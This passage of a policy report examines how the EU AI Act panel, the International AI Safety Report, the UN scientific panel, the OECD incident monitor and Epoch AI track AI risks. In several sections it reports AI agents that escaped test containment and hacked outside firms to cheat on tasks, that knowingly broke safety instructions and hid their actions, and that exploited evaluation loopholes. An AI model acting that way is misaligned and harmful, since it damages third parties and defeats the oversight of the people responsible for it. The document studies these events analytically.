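Other official texts make the power sound more like a duty. The European Commission's (2025) call for candidates listed alerting the AI Office among the panel's tasks. Recital 163, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, goes further. The panel may provide alerts "in certain cases", and this "should be the case" where it suspects a concrete risk (text from Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* page). The recital also describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations", whereas under Article 90 the Commission only "may" use its powers. Recitals help judges to interpret a law but can't override its articles, so Recital 163 would create little legal risk for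 a member who stayed silent.

The firmest obligation falls on the AI Office, which must evaluate every alert it receives and reach a decision. Most recipients of the warnings described so far had to do less. Burnham, for example, could have ignored the British directors' letter.

### The panel's record in 2026

The European Commission invited applications to the panel in June 2025 and announced the 60 members almost a year later, on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

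On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology. They discussed incidents in which companies had lost control of their models, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and recursive self-improvement. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations.

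Panel members then contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent the two companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that the Commission also asked about signs that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

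Within five months, the panel had helped to shape an inquiry into two of the leading AI companies. But the AI Office, which it advised, was already concerned, and the incidents were public, so the office would have learned little from an alert. The episode is evidence that the Commission listens to the panel, but it doesn't show whether members would raise a danger that nobody else had noticed.

The panel met in person for the first time at its second regular meeting, on 23 November. Members were still deciding the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission invited them to suggest further topics.

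The Commission's account of that meeting mentions no alert. This is weak evidence that there hasn't been one, because the regulation doesn't require the secretariat to publish alerts. It requires publication only of the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where they would reveal secrets. An alert that the AI Office received and closed might therefore never become public. In early November the panel's web page listed the members, with their biographies and declarations of interest, but no opinions.

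The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and did not change the alert procedure (text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Their only direct change to the panel concerns the fees that national governments may have to pay when they ask its members for help. Under the amendments, the AI Office is also to receive "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget process, and can inspect the European premises of companies that run certain products, such as chatbots, on their own models, but the panel gained no new access to information.

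### Models that are not on sale in Europe

It is unclear how far an alert could apply to an unreleased model. Euronews noted that the autumn incidents raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. However, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* summarises an argument by a commentator named Farrell that the Act covers a model's whole life, including pre-training, the large-scale first stage of its training. On this view, the AI Office could seek some oversight of Mythos if Anthropic planned to offer it in the EU.

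If the Act applies only to models intended for the European market, the panel would have had no clear legal basis for an alert about the US-only release of Mythos 5.1, even if the release had alarmed it. But a model that breaks out of a test can attack a European company even if its developer never meant to sell it in Europe.

### Is the power useful if nobody uses it?

The power to issue alerts can influence the AI Office even if the panel never uses it. Staff who dismiss an informal concern know that a majority of the panel can turn it into a formal alert, with a deadline and a written record. If the office closed the matter and the danger later proved real, it would have to explain its decision. An alert could also help the Commission defend a decision to investigate a company, since independent experts would already have given reasons for it.

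The panel may be most useful for checking which models belong in the strictest category. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell complain that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what companies declare about their own models. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. A panel member who suspected that a company had understated its training compute could use the second ground for an alert, without having to show that the model had done any harm.

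Farrell argues more broadly that Europe should combine expertise like the British institute's with its own legal powers, including by strengthening the panel. That institute published tests of Mythos's hacking ability within six days, but it depended on Anthropic's goodwill for access to the model. The access dispute a few months later strengthened Farrell's argument.

The panel's rules give good reason to expect few alerts. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so a member who prepares an alert on their own initiative does so unpaid, on top of another job. With 60 members, the panel also risks the bystander effect that Proctor describes in intelligence agencies.

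The AI Office also has other people watching for danger. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired outside specialists, including METR, to help its regulators spot signs of models evading human oversight. If these contractors see evidence before the panel does, they will presumably take it straight to the officials who hired them.

Panel members have some ways around their dependence on the AI Office. Three members can ask the chair to arrange a hearing with outside witnesses, though the chair may decline. The secretariat must publish the hearing's conclusions, so a hearing could serve as a mild public warning, similar to the "observations" of Denmark's Systemic Risk Council. The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, which would give them a much closer look at it.

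The panel will probably use its power rarely. When its members and the AI Office agree, a meeting like the one on 9 October is quicker than a vote of 60 people. A formal alert is more useful when they disagree, but the panel is also weakest then, because the office can refuse its request for data and close its alert. Members are in the strongest position when they can test a model themselves, but they can usually do that only after its release, when criminals may also be able to use it.

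## The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who sits on the EU's panel, also chairs the International AI Safety Report. The report reviews existing research on advanced AI and assesses how much of it governments should believe. Its writers don't test models and can't issue formal alerts. The work is slow, and they have admitted that AI changes too fast for a yearly report.

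### Who writes it and who has the last word

The report originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments wanted a common account of the science. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) followed six months later. Britain still hosts the project through its AI Security Institute, which runs the secretariat jointly with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The Crown owns the publication.

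The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), has more than 30 writers. Outside specialists read the early drafts. An advisory panel nominated by governments, senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society then commented on a full draft. Altogether, more than 100 experts took part. The writers decided which comments to accept, and Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the report.

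Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to the report's advisory panel. The panel gave "technical feedback only" and the writers had full discretion over the content, so no government could strike out a sentence. By contrast, every agency on the old Watch Committee had to agree on the wording.

The United States is not among the 29 countries with a nominee, although many of the leading AI companies are American. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did review the draft.

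The International AI Safety Report records disagreement in its text. On jobs, for example, it says that some economists expect new work to make up for what AI takes over, while others think employment and wages could fall a long way. It does not say how many economists hold each view. The report also notes that contributors "differ on some points", and a disclaimer warns that it may not represent the views of any individual contributor, including Bengio.

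The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. It describes measures that governments or companies could take, such as "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises in advance to take a particular step if a model shows a particular ability. The rule against recommendations keeps the writers from becoming advocates, and probably makes it easier for countries as different as China, France and Saudi Arabia to take part.

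### The editions so far

| Publication | Date | Time since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | – |
| First full report | January 2025 | About 8 months |
| First Key Update, on capabilities and their risks | 15 October 2025 | More than 8 months |
| Second Key Update, on managing the risks | 25 November 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | 10 weeks |

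The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) came out shortly before an international AI summit in Paris, and the second came out shortly before one in India. This timing guarantees the report an audience of ministers, but it also means that the publication date depends more on the diplomatic schedule than on developments in AI.

Key Updates are shorter reports on one or two subjects. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) began them because important changes could happen within "months, sometimes weeks", as the foreword to the first one put it. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, gives an example. When the first full edition appeared, models that reason step by step were new and nobody was sure what they would lead to. By October, millions of people were using them every day.

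The second update came only 41 days after the first, so the team can work quickly. But the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025), a web page revised in June 2026, still listed only two updates, and by early December there was no public sign of a third or of another full edition. That is a ten-month gap in a year when AI models broke out of tests and the US government forced a company to withdraw two models, so a lack of material can't explain it. Some of the effort may have moved to a new UN panel, which Bengio also helps to lead.

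### How long a finding takes to reach readers

AI systems reached gold-medal standard for the first time at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Bengio and colleagues listed this among the main developments in the edition of 3 February 2026, about 28 weeks later. The first Key Update, which covered capabilities, came out about 12 weeks after the olympiad.

One study estimates that the length of software tasks leading models can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows two- to threefold in the 28 weeks before a finding appears in the next full edition.

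Some of the delay was unavoidable. The International AI Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025, which left about nine weeks for review and editing. Even the newest evidence was therefore about nine weeks old when ministers could read the report.

The delay can be much longer when a development just misses an edition, as Mythos Preview did. Anthropic published its technical report on the model's hacking ability on 7 April 2026, nine weeks after the second edition. The AI Security Institute published its test results within six days, but readers who rely on the full editions will have waited ten months if the third comes out in February 2027.

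### The evidence dilemma and the road to 2030

The International AI Safety Report is meant to help governments with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI gains new abilities quickly, but evidence about the risks builds up slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work or even do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to the risks.

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report is narrower than the first, partly for this reason. It leaves out several subjects, including copyright and environmental damage, and concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, where the science is least developed.

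In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But the International AI Safety Report also says it is hard to judge how much material barriers still hold people back. This matters to a minister deciding whether to make every company that sells synthetic DNA check its customers. If the barriers are still high, the checks will cost money and prevent very little, but if they are low, an attack could happen while the minister waits for proof. The report describes the uncertainty carefully but does not advise on whether to order the checks.

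A warning analyst faces the same trade-off between being late and being wrong, but has to choose, whereas the report can describe the dilemma without resolving it. Its summary also says little about which mistake is worse. A government can usually repeal a bad rule, even if the people who benefit from it resist, but it can't reverse a pandemic. For the gravest risks, this seems a good reason to act on weaker evidence than officials would normally want.

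The 2026 edition looks ahead more than the first did and treats three paths for AI progress to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or level off, perhaps for lack of data or energy. It could continue at its recent pace, or it could accelerate dramatically, for example if AI begins to speed up AI research. The report illustrates this range with four OECD scenarios, and the Forecasting Research Institute collaborated on forecasts. The summary does not identify the most likely path.

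A range from stagnation to dramatic acceleration is hard to prove wrong and doesn't give a government much to plan around. It is more useful as a list of things to watch. Almost ten months later, the directors of the AI Security Institute told Burnham there was evidence that AI was speeding up its own development, the condition that Bengio and colleagues had attached to the fastest path. A warning office would have kept checking for that evidence and told someone when it appeared, but nobody had given Bengio and colleagues that job.

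### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, although two of the members are American. Bengio and Maria Ressa of the Philippines co-chair the panel.

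Its mandate is similar to that of the International AI Safety Report. Members assess existing research and write an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which they present at a UN conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They can also issue thematic briefs whenever they think it necessary. They may not accept instructions from any government, and the UN does not review or approve their findings.

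The General Assembly limited the panel to non-military uses of AI. Members take this to exclude chemical and biological risks that concern the military, so they could write about a terrorist who used AI to make a virus, but probably not about an army that did the same.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) produced its first report, a preliminary one, in three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The panel released it on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, and plans a full report in 2027. The text represents "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. It cites Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, which came out in April, 85 days before the panel's release.

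The UN report covers many more topics than the International AI Safety Report, including farming, children's rights and the thousands of languages that AI handles badly. Its account of advanced AI is similar, though. The panel borrows the evidence dilemma from the older report, but its summary emphasizes evidence that arrives too late and omits the danger of acting too early.

The similarity isn't surprising, because the three bodies draw on some of the same people. Besides Bengio, two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the EU's scientific panel, and Miles Brundage, another member of that panel, reviewed the edition informally. Few people know this subject well, so some overlap is inevitable. But a government that hears the same concern from all three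 bodies should not count it as three independent opinions.

### The September brief

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). The UN panel made the attack the subject of its first thematic brief, released on 21 September, between seven and twelve weeks later. It published an unedited version so that world leaders meeting in New York could have it in time.

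According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its developers did not intend, was able to pursue that goal, and ran in surroundings that did not stop it. In July all three conditions occurred together in a real system. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cyber security. The panel was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done.

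The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. This is close to what a warning analyst should do. The panel also named the company involved, which makes it clearer who should act.

The February edition of the International AI Safety Report stated that current AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, which it defined as systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The July attack makes that statement look complacent, though it may still have been right by the report's definition, because people did stop the agents. The UN panel uses a broader definition, under which humans have lost control if they can't reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. An official could easily miss this difference, and one who remembered only the report's reassuring statement would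 have been badly prepared for the July attack.

The same summary also noted that models were getting better at telling tests from real use and at finding loopholes in evaluations. The agents that escaped their containment in July did so to cheat on their tasks. The February edition therefore contained a good clue five months ahead, but it was one finding among many, and nobody in particular was told to act on it.

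### Do such reports help anyone to warn?

Supporters of these reports think governments need a shared understanding before they can agree on anything. When the panel released its first report, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) proposes using the panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" for the next round of talks.

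A six-month-old edition of the report can still save a lot of time in an emergency. The UN panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Suppose someone calls a minister in one of these countries to say that agents in a test have escaped and attacked a company. A minister who knows the February edition can immediately ask whether the agents understood that the target was real. One who doesn't may first need to be told what an AI agent is, and may reasonably wonder whether the caller is exaggerating.

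Synthesis reports such as the International AI Safety Report are too slow to warn anyone. Even the September brief took at least seven weeks, and it dealt with an attack that had already happened. Critics say synthesis and consensus make such reports both slow and bland, but consensus is probably not the main cause of the delay. The International AI Safety Report doesn't require agreement, yet its full editions are slower than the UN panel's work, which requires broad agreement. Most of the time seems to go on collecting evidence, reviewing drafts and waiting for the next summit.

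Consensus may do more harm to the wording. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, complains that the preliminary report's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it. This weakens the report as a warning, because a minister who reads that "AI" deceives people doesn't learn which company to call. The September brief partly addresses the complaint, since it covers one company's agents and criticises how developers train them.

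Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels depend on a fragile balance. Scientists need freedom from political influence, while governments need assessments that take account of political realities. Frequent alarms could upset that balance, especially if some proved false. A panel that never raised an alarm would avoid that risk but be of little use in an emergency.

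These reports are therefore best suited to decisions that take years, such as whether to train government testers or write a law on reporting incidents. When a danger is weeks away, governments need someone who can tell them directly. Bengio did this in September, when he spoke to the UN Security Council two days after the UN panel released its brief. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he records telling its members that they faced "an unprecedented threat" and that AI companies had no convincing technical solution to the risks they admitted creating. Neither of the bodies he leads requires its chair to give such speeches, and his successors may prefer not to.

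## The OECD AI Policy Observatory and its incident monitor

The two reports that Bengio helps to lead take months to reach a minister. The OECD AI Policy Observatory, a public website about AI policy, has an incident monitor that is much quicker, because software adds entries every day. But the monitor's published method doesn't make anyone responsible for telling a government about an alarming entry.

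### What the Observatory is for

The OECD launched the Observatory in February 2020 to help countries apply its AI Principles, standards for trustworthy AI that OECD members adopted in May 2019. More than 50 countries now endorse the Principles, according to OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Most of the Observatory's site is for reference. An official drafting a national AI strategy can look up what other governments have done, compare AI investment across countries, or browse a catalogue of tools for making AI systems trustworthy.

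The OECD's *A platform to share and shape AI policies* states the Observatory's founding aim as helping countries "enable, nurture and monitor" the responsible development of AI. The mandate therefore includes monitoring but not warning.

The Observatory serves governments and ultimately answers to them. According to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability*, it supplies evidence to the OECD, which has 38 member countries, and to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), whose work has merged with that of OECD members. National officials discuss and approve the OECD's formal papers on AI before publication.

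### How the incident monitor works

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury to people or damage to their health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

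An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. For example, a driverless car running a red light at an empty crossing is a hazard, while one hitting a cyclist is an incident. Hazards are the closest the monitor comes to warnings, although "plausibly" could mean almost any probability.

OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news story becomes an entry:

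1. Event Registry, a news-tracking platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". The monitor takes the events tagged with AI terms, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, throws out events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, using a short summary of each.
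3. The models then classify the individual articles, and the most common answer wins. If two out of three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard, even if the summary suggested an incident.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, industry and type of harm. It works from three articles, chosen partly by how highly their outlets rank in their own countries.
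5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The process runs daily and covers events from one to four days earlier. Of the bodies described so far, only the tsunami centres are reliably faster. This speed reduces accuracy, since the published method includes no human check and the OECD states that it doesn't verify the information. The OECD also acknowledges that the press probably reports only some of the incidents that happen.

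### The Hugging Face attack in the monitor

The monitor's entry on the July attack by OpenAI's models, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 21 July. If that is when the story broke, the daily schedule would have put the entry online between 22 and 25 July, about two months before the UN panel's brief on the attack. An official who had missed the news could have read the essentials in under a minute. According to the entry, the models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a cybersecurity test, but they stole no customer data, and both companies had since strengthened their safeguards.

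The labels are less reliable. The software classified the attack as an incident because it disrupted "critical infrastructure", a term more often used for power stations and hospitals. Yet the entry lists only economic and reputational harm, not harm to infrastructure.

Nine days later, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) recorded that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems. This time the software classified the incident as harm to property and a breach of rights. The two cases were similar, but an analyst counting attacks on critical infrastructure might include only the first.

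The Anthropic case also shows how much the monitor depends on the press. The break-ins took place between April and July, according to a later entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The monitor could not record them until Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, at least three months after the first.

That later entry, dated 1 September, and two entries from 10 August count the same break-ins again, so one company's disclosure features in at least four entries. Of the August entries, OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) combines the break-ins with incidents involving OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot, while OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) is about the reaction in Congress.

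The duplication occurs because the software adds new articles to an event for only four days. The OECD says that later articles are likely to become separate events. The monitor may therefore count an incident more times the longer newspapers cover it.

### What a rising count means

According to OECD figures, the monitor held about 18,935 entries when the newest was from 10 November 2026 and about 19,565 when the newest was from 2 December, an increase of roughly 29 a day. The methodology page gives two averages, around 10 and 30 a day, and the recent growth fits the second.

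A higher count doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Suppose the press covers 1,000 AI events a day, of which 30 are incidents or hazards. A year later it covers 2,000, of which 50 are. The count has risen by two-thirds, but the share has fallen from 3 to 2.5 per cent. AI may have become more dangerous, or editors may have assigned more reporters to it. The share is also unreliable, because more stories about new products would lower it even if the harm were growing.

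According to the monitor's front page, incidents are getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news (OECD). The falling share helps correct the impression that a rising count proves a crisis, but it shouldn't reassure anybody.

According to its methodology page, the OECD classified events with traditional machine-learning techniques until November 2024, when it changed its method. Until the OECD finishes reclassifying the old entries, a change in long-term trends around that date may also reflect the new method.

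An OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), uses the data more carefully. It sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and examines whether each theme's share of the coverage is growing, shrinking or coming and going. The results show what the press is paying attention to, and an official can compare them with better evidence about the harm itself.

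The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, is much smaller. Anyone can submit a report, and human reviewers decide what to include. From February to April 2026 the AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 incidents, about as many as the OECD's monitor gains in four days. Many were old cases that an editor had found by searching news sources in places such as the Balkans. The database also groups similar cases as "variants" of the first one reported, and its editors pick out related incidents for readers. It is the better source for studying how AI systems fail, but its counts include so many old cases that they are a poor measure of what is happening this month.

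### A common form for reporting incidents

Countries cannot easily combine their records if each describes incidents differently. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) propose a standard form in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 possible items from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD website on product recalls, and cut them to 29.

Only seven fields in an incident report are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's role, details of the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the company behind it are all optional. Leaving these four optional helps people who know only some of the details, such as a patient harmed by hospital software, but a warning officer would want them first.

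The form is a template and, unlike some laws, doesn't require companies to report anything. The OECD planned to test it by letting people submit incidents directly to the monitor, but the methodology page still describes that process as under development. Direct submissions would make the monitor much more useful for warning, because it could record an incident before any journalist had heard of it.

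### The Capability Indicators

The monitor covers things that have already gone wrong. In June 2025, the OECD also released its AI Capability Indicators, which compare what AI can do with human abilities in nine areas, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation. Each area has five levels, from problems that AI has already solved to performance that matches every aspect of the human ability.

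A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists helped build the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them. They used test results where good tests existed and expert judgement elsewhere. They rated the best AI at level 3 in language, creativity, vision, and knowledge and memory, and at level 2 in the other five areas, including problem solving and social interaction.

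The experts finalised those ratings in November 2024. According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, they left "reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step, for the next edition. The ratings therefore exclude DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning model that shocked American policymakers in early 2025.

The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, along with a monthly survey of experts. It also planned for experts to study research plans in the field and work out where breakthroughs might come next, which would be real warning work. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of revised ratings. The project's web page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, instead features a new measure of how closely AI's abilities match the demands of different jobs. *The OECD AI exposure measure* finds the closest match in administrative work and routine information processing.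 This is a sensible use of the indicators, which came from the OECD's centre for research on education.

They suit security less well, partly because they are two years old. None of the nine covers hacking or biology. A rating also reflects the highest level at which AI performs reliably, which is the right test for an employer but not for a defender. A model that breaks into a network only once in ten attempts is still very useful to a criminal who can run it a hundred times.

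### Four paths to 2030

The OECD's most forward-looking work is *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, February 2026), which describes four scenarios based on evidence up to October 2025. It makes them concrete by extending the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. For software tasks, that length had been doubling every seven months.

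| Scenario | Assumption about task length | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Doubles once more, then stops | Does tasks that take people hours, with a lot of help |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | Does well-defined tasks that take people hours or days |
| Progress continues | Doubling continues at the same pace | Does many professional tasks that take people a month |
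| Progress accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks |

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities for their four scenarios because they consider the future too uncertain. The experts they consulted had a central expectation for 2030, something like the two middle scenarios, but accepted that a much wider range was possible. A reader who sees only the four headings could easily assume the scenarios are equally likely.

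The fastest scenario is very sensitive to its assumptions, and the paper calls the figure of 10 per cent "relatively arbitrary". AI would reach that level in 2027 if each doubling were 30 per cent faster than the last, in 2034 if each were 3 per cent faster, and in 2037 if there were no acceleration.

The paper's most urgent point, the possibility of 2027, appears in an annex on page 61. The chart that nobody acted on in the invented hospital case was similarly far back, on page 60. Hobbs and colleagues weren't trying to predict 2027 and had no reason to put an arbitrary calculation on the front page. But a warning analyst would also have asked what evidence would show that the doublings were speeding up, and who would be looking for it.

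Some of that evidence came within the year, from the British institute's shorter doubling time for hacking tasks and METR's study of Anthropic. Both make an early stall much harder to believe than it was in October 2025.

### Who finds out when something changes?

Neither the monitor's methodology nor the published plans for the indicators include a threshold at which OECD staff must contact someone, so a government has to visit the website and notice the change. In May 2026, for example, ten weeks before the entry on Hugging Face, OECD's *AI Systems Accelerate Cybersecurity Risks and Real-World Incidents* (2026) recorded that authorities and experts were warning of urgent threats to critical infrastructure. The monitor stored these warnings with thousands of other entries.

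An automatic alert would be easy to add, but it would be hard to choose what should trigger it. An email for every entry would mean about 30 a day, and most officials would soon stop reading them. An alert sent only for a "serious incident", the second-highest of the five severity levels on the common reporting form, would have missed the Hugging Face attack, which the monitor's software labelled an "AI incident" in an entry that also calls it "unprecedented". Someone would have to read the entries and judge which ones warrant an alert.

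That person would then have to speak for 38 governments that work by consensus. The expert group first discussed the common reporting form in February 2024, GPAI approved it that December, and the final version is dated March 2025. The form was uncontroversial and still took 13 months. An official statement that one member's companies have built something dangerous could take longer, because that member would have to agree to it.

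OECD staff can publish faster if their work carries less authority. The second page of the trajectories paper has a notice that it should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its members, and every entry in the monitor has a similar notice. A minister who wants to ignore bad news from either source can cite these notices as a reason.

The members could reduce this problem by agreeing on the response in advance. For instance, they might require the staff to write to every government within a week whenever an indicator rises by a full level. Countries would probably accept such a rule more easily before anyone knew whose companies would trigger it.

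### The case for a shared record

Unlike the British institute, the Observatory can keep working when a company or government withholds a model, because its monitor depends on newspapers. They had plenty to report in the summer of 2026, even when the companies did not want the coverage. The Observatory is also open to countries that cannot afford their own testing laboratory.

The OECD's trajectories paper contributed to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, and the report's writers advised on the paper. Bengio and a researcher from the AI Security Institute were among the experts interviewed. This sharing is efficient, but it is another reason not to count similar conclusions from these bodies as independent.

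The strongest argument for keeping the record is that warning units need past cases to set thresholds. Tsunami centres have plenty, the Watch Committee lacked them, and AI is somewhere in between. A good catalogue of incidents and near misses would help a warning officer judge whether a new escape from a test was routine or unprecedented. Over time, it could also show which small failures tend to come before large ones.

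The monitor counts some events several times and gives similar events different labels, so it isn't yet that catalogue. The AI Incident Database is compiled more carefully but adds only about one case a day. A few hundred checked entries would be more useful to a warning officer than 20,000 unchecked ones. The OECD and the database already work together, so human editors could review the monitor's most serious entries each week and merge the duplicates.

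## Epoch AI, METR and other independent trackers

The OECD's monitor can record a change only after a newspaper has reported it. Two private research groups, Epoch AI and METR, try to detect changes sooner by measuring the technology itself. Most of their publications are free, but no government office is required to read them.

### What Epoch AI counts

Epoch AI keeps public databases of AI models, data centres, chip sales and AI companies. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that the AI computing capacity added each quarter was doubling every nine months. Epoch AI had also traced where the chips went, and found that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China since 2022.

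These figures work much like the Watch Committee's indicators, because a company that wants to train a much larger model first has to buy chips and find a building and electricity for them. Large data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide, so an analyst can see some of next year's capacity in advance.

Computing power is a poor guide to what models will be able to do, though. Better training methods don't appear in chip shipping records, and anyone who judged China by its share of chips would have underestimated DeepSeek in early 2025.

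### Putting every model on one scale

Epoch AI tracks models' abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark stops being useful once most models pass it, as had happened with the science questions in the American centre's assessment of GLM-5.2. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one score, according to Epoch AI's overview.

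The method comes from item response theory, which the American centre also used. Examiners developed it to compare students who had sat different papers. Epoch AI predicts a model's score on a benchmark with this formula:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- P is the model's expected score on the benchmark, from 0 to 1.
- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI score.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale as C.
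- α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as models become more capable.
- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the formula gives a score of 50 per cent. A more capable model scores higher and a less capable one lower.

C, D and α are all unknown beforehand, so the software estimates them together by finding the values that best fit models' actual scores. A model's estimated capability depends on how hard its benchmarks are, which is in turn estimated from how well capable models do on them. Chess ratings work in a similar way, and both methods succeed because the competitors overlap. Two models can have comparable ECI scores without having taken the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they took.

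Because the scale has no natural zero, Epoch AI fixed two points by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation ignores release dates, so any trend over time comes from the test scores.

In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The table applies the formula to both. Of its three benchmarks, ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) are real and have the same difficulty but different slopes, and the third is invented.

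| Benchmark | Difficulty (D) | Slope (α) | Expected score, GPT-6 Astra | Expected score, Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 145.4 | 0.21 | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| WeirdML | 145.4 | 0.08 | 87% | 91% |
| Invented harder test | 170 | 0.21 | 45% | 70% |

The two models score almost the same on ARC-AGI because it is far too easy for both, but the harder test separates them easily. Epoch AI therefore needs a steady supply of new benchmarks, and it includes a model in the index only if at least four of the model's scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent.

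### Five points in two months

The best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the five-point gain from GPT-6 Astra to Fable 5.2 would have taken about four months. Fable 5.2 was released only about two months after GPT-6 Astra, which put it about two months ahead of that trend. Bogaart and colleagues also place it above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

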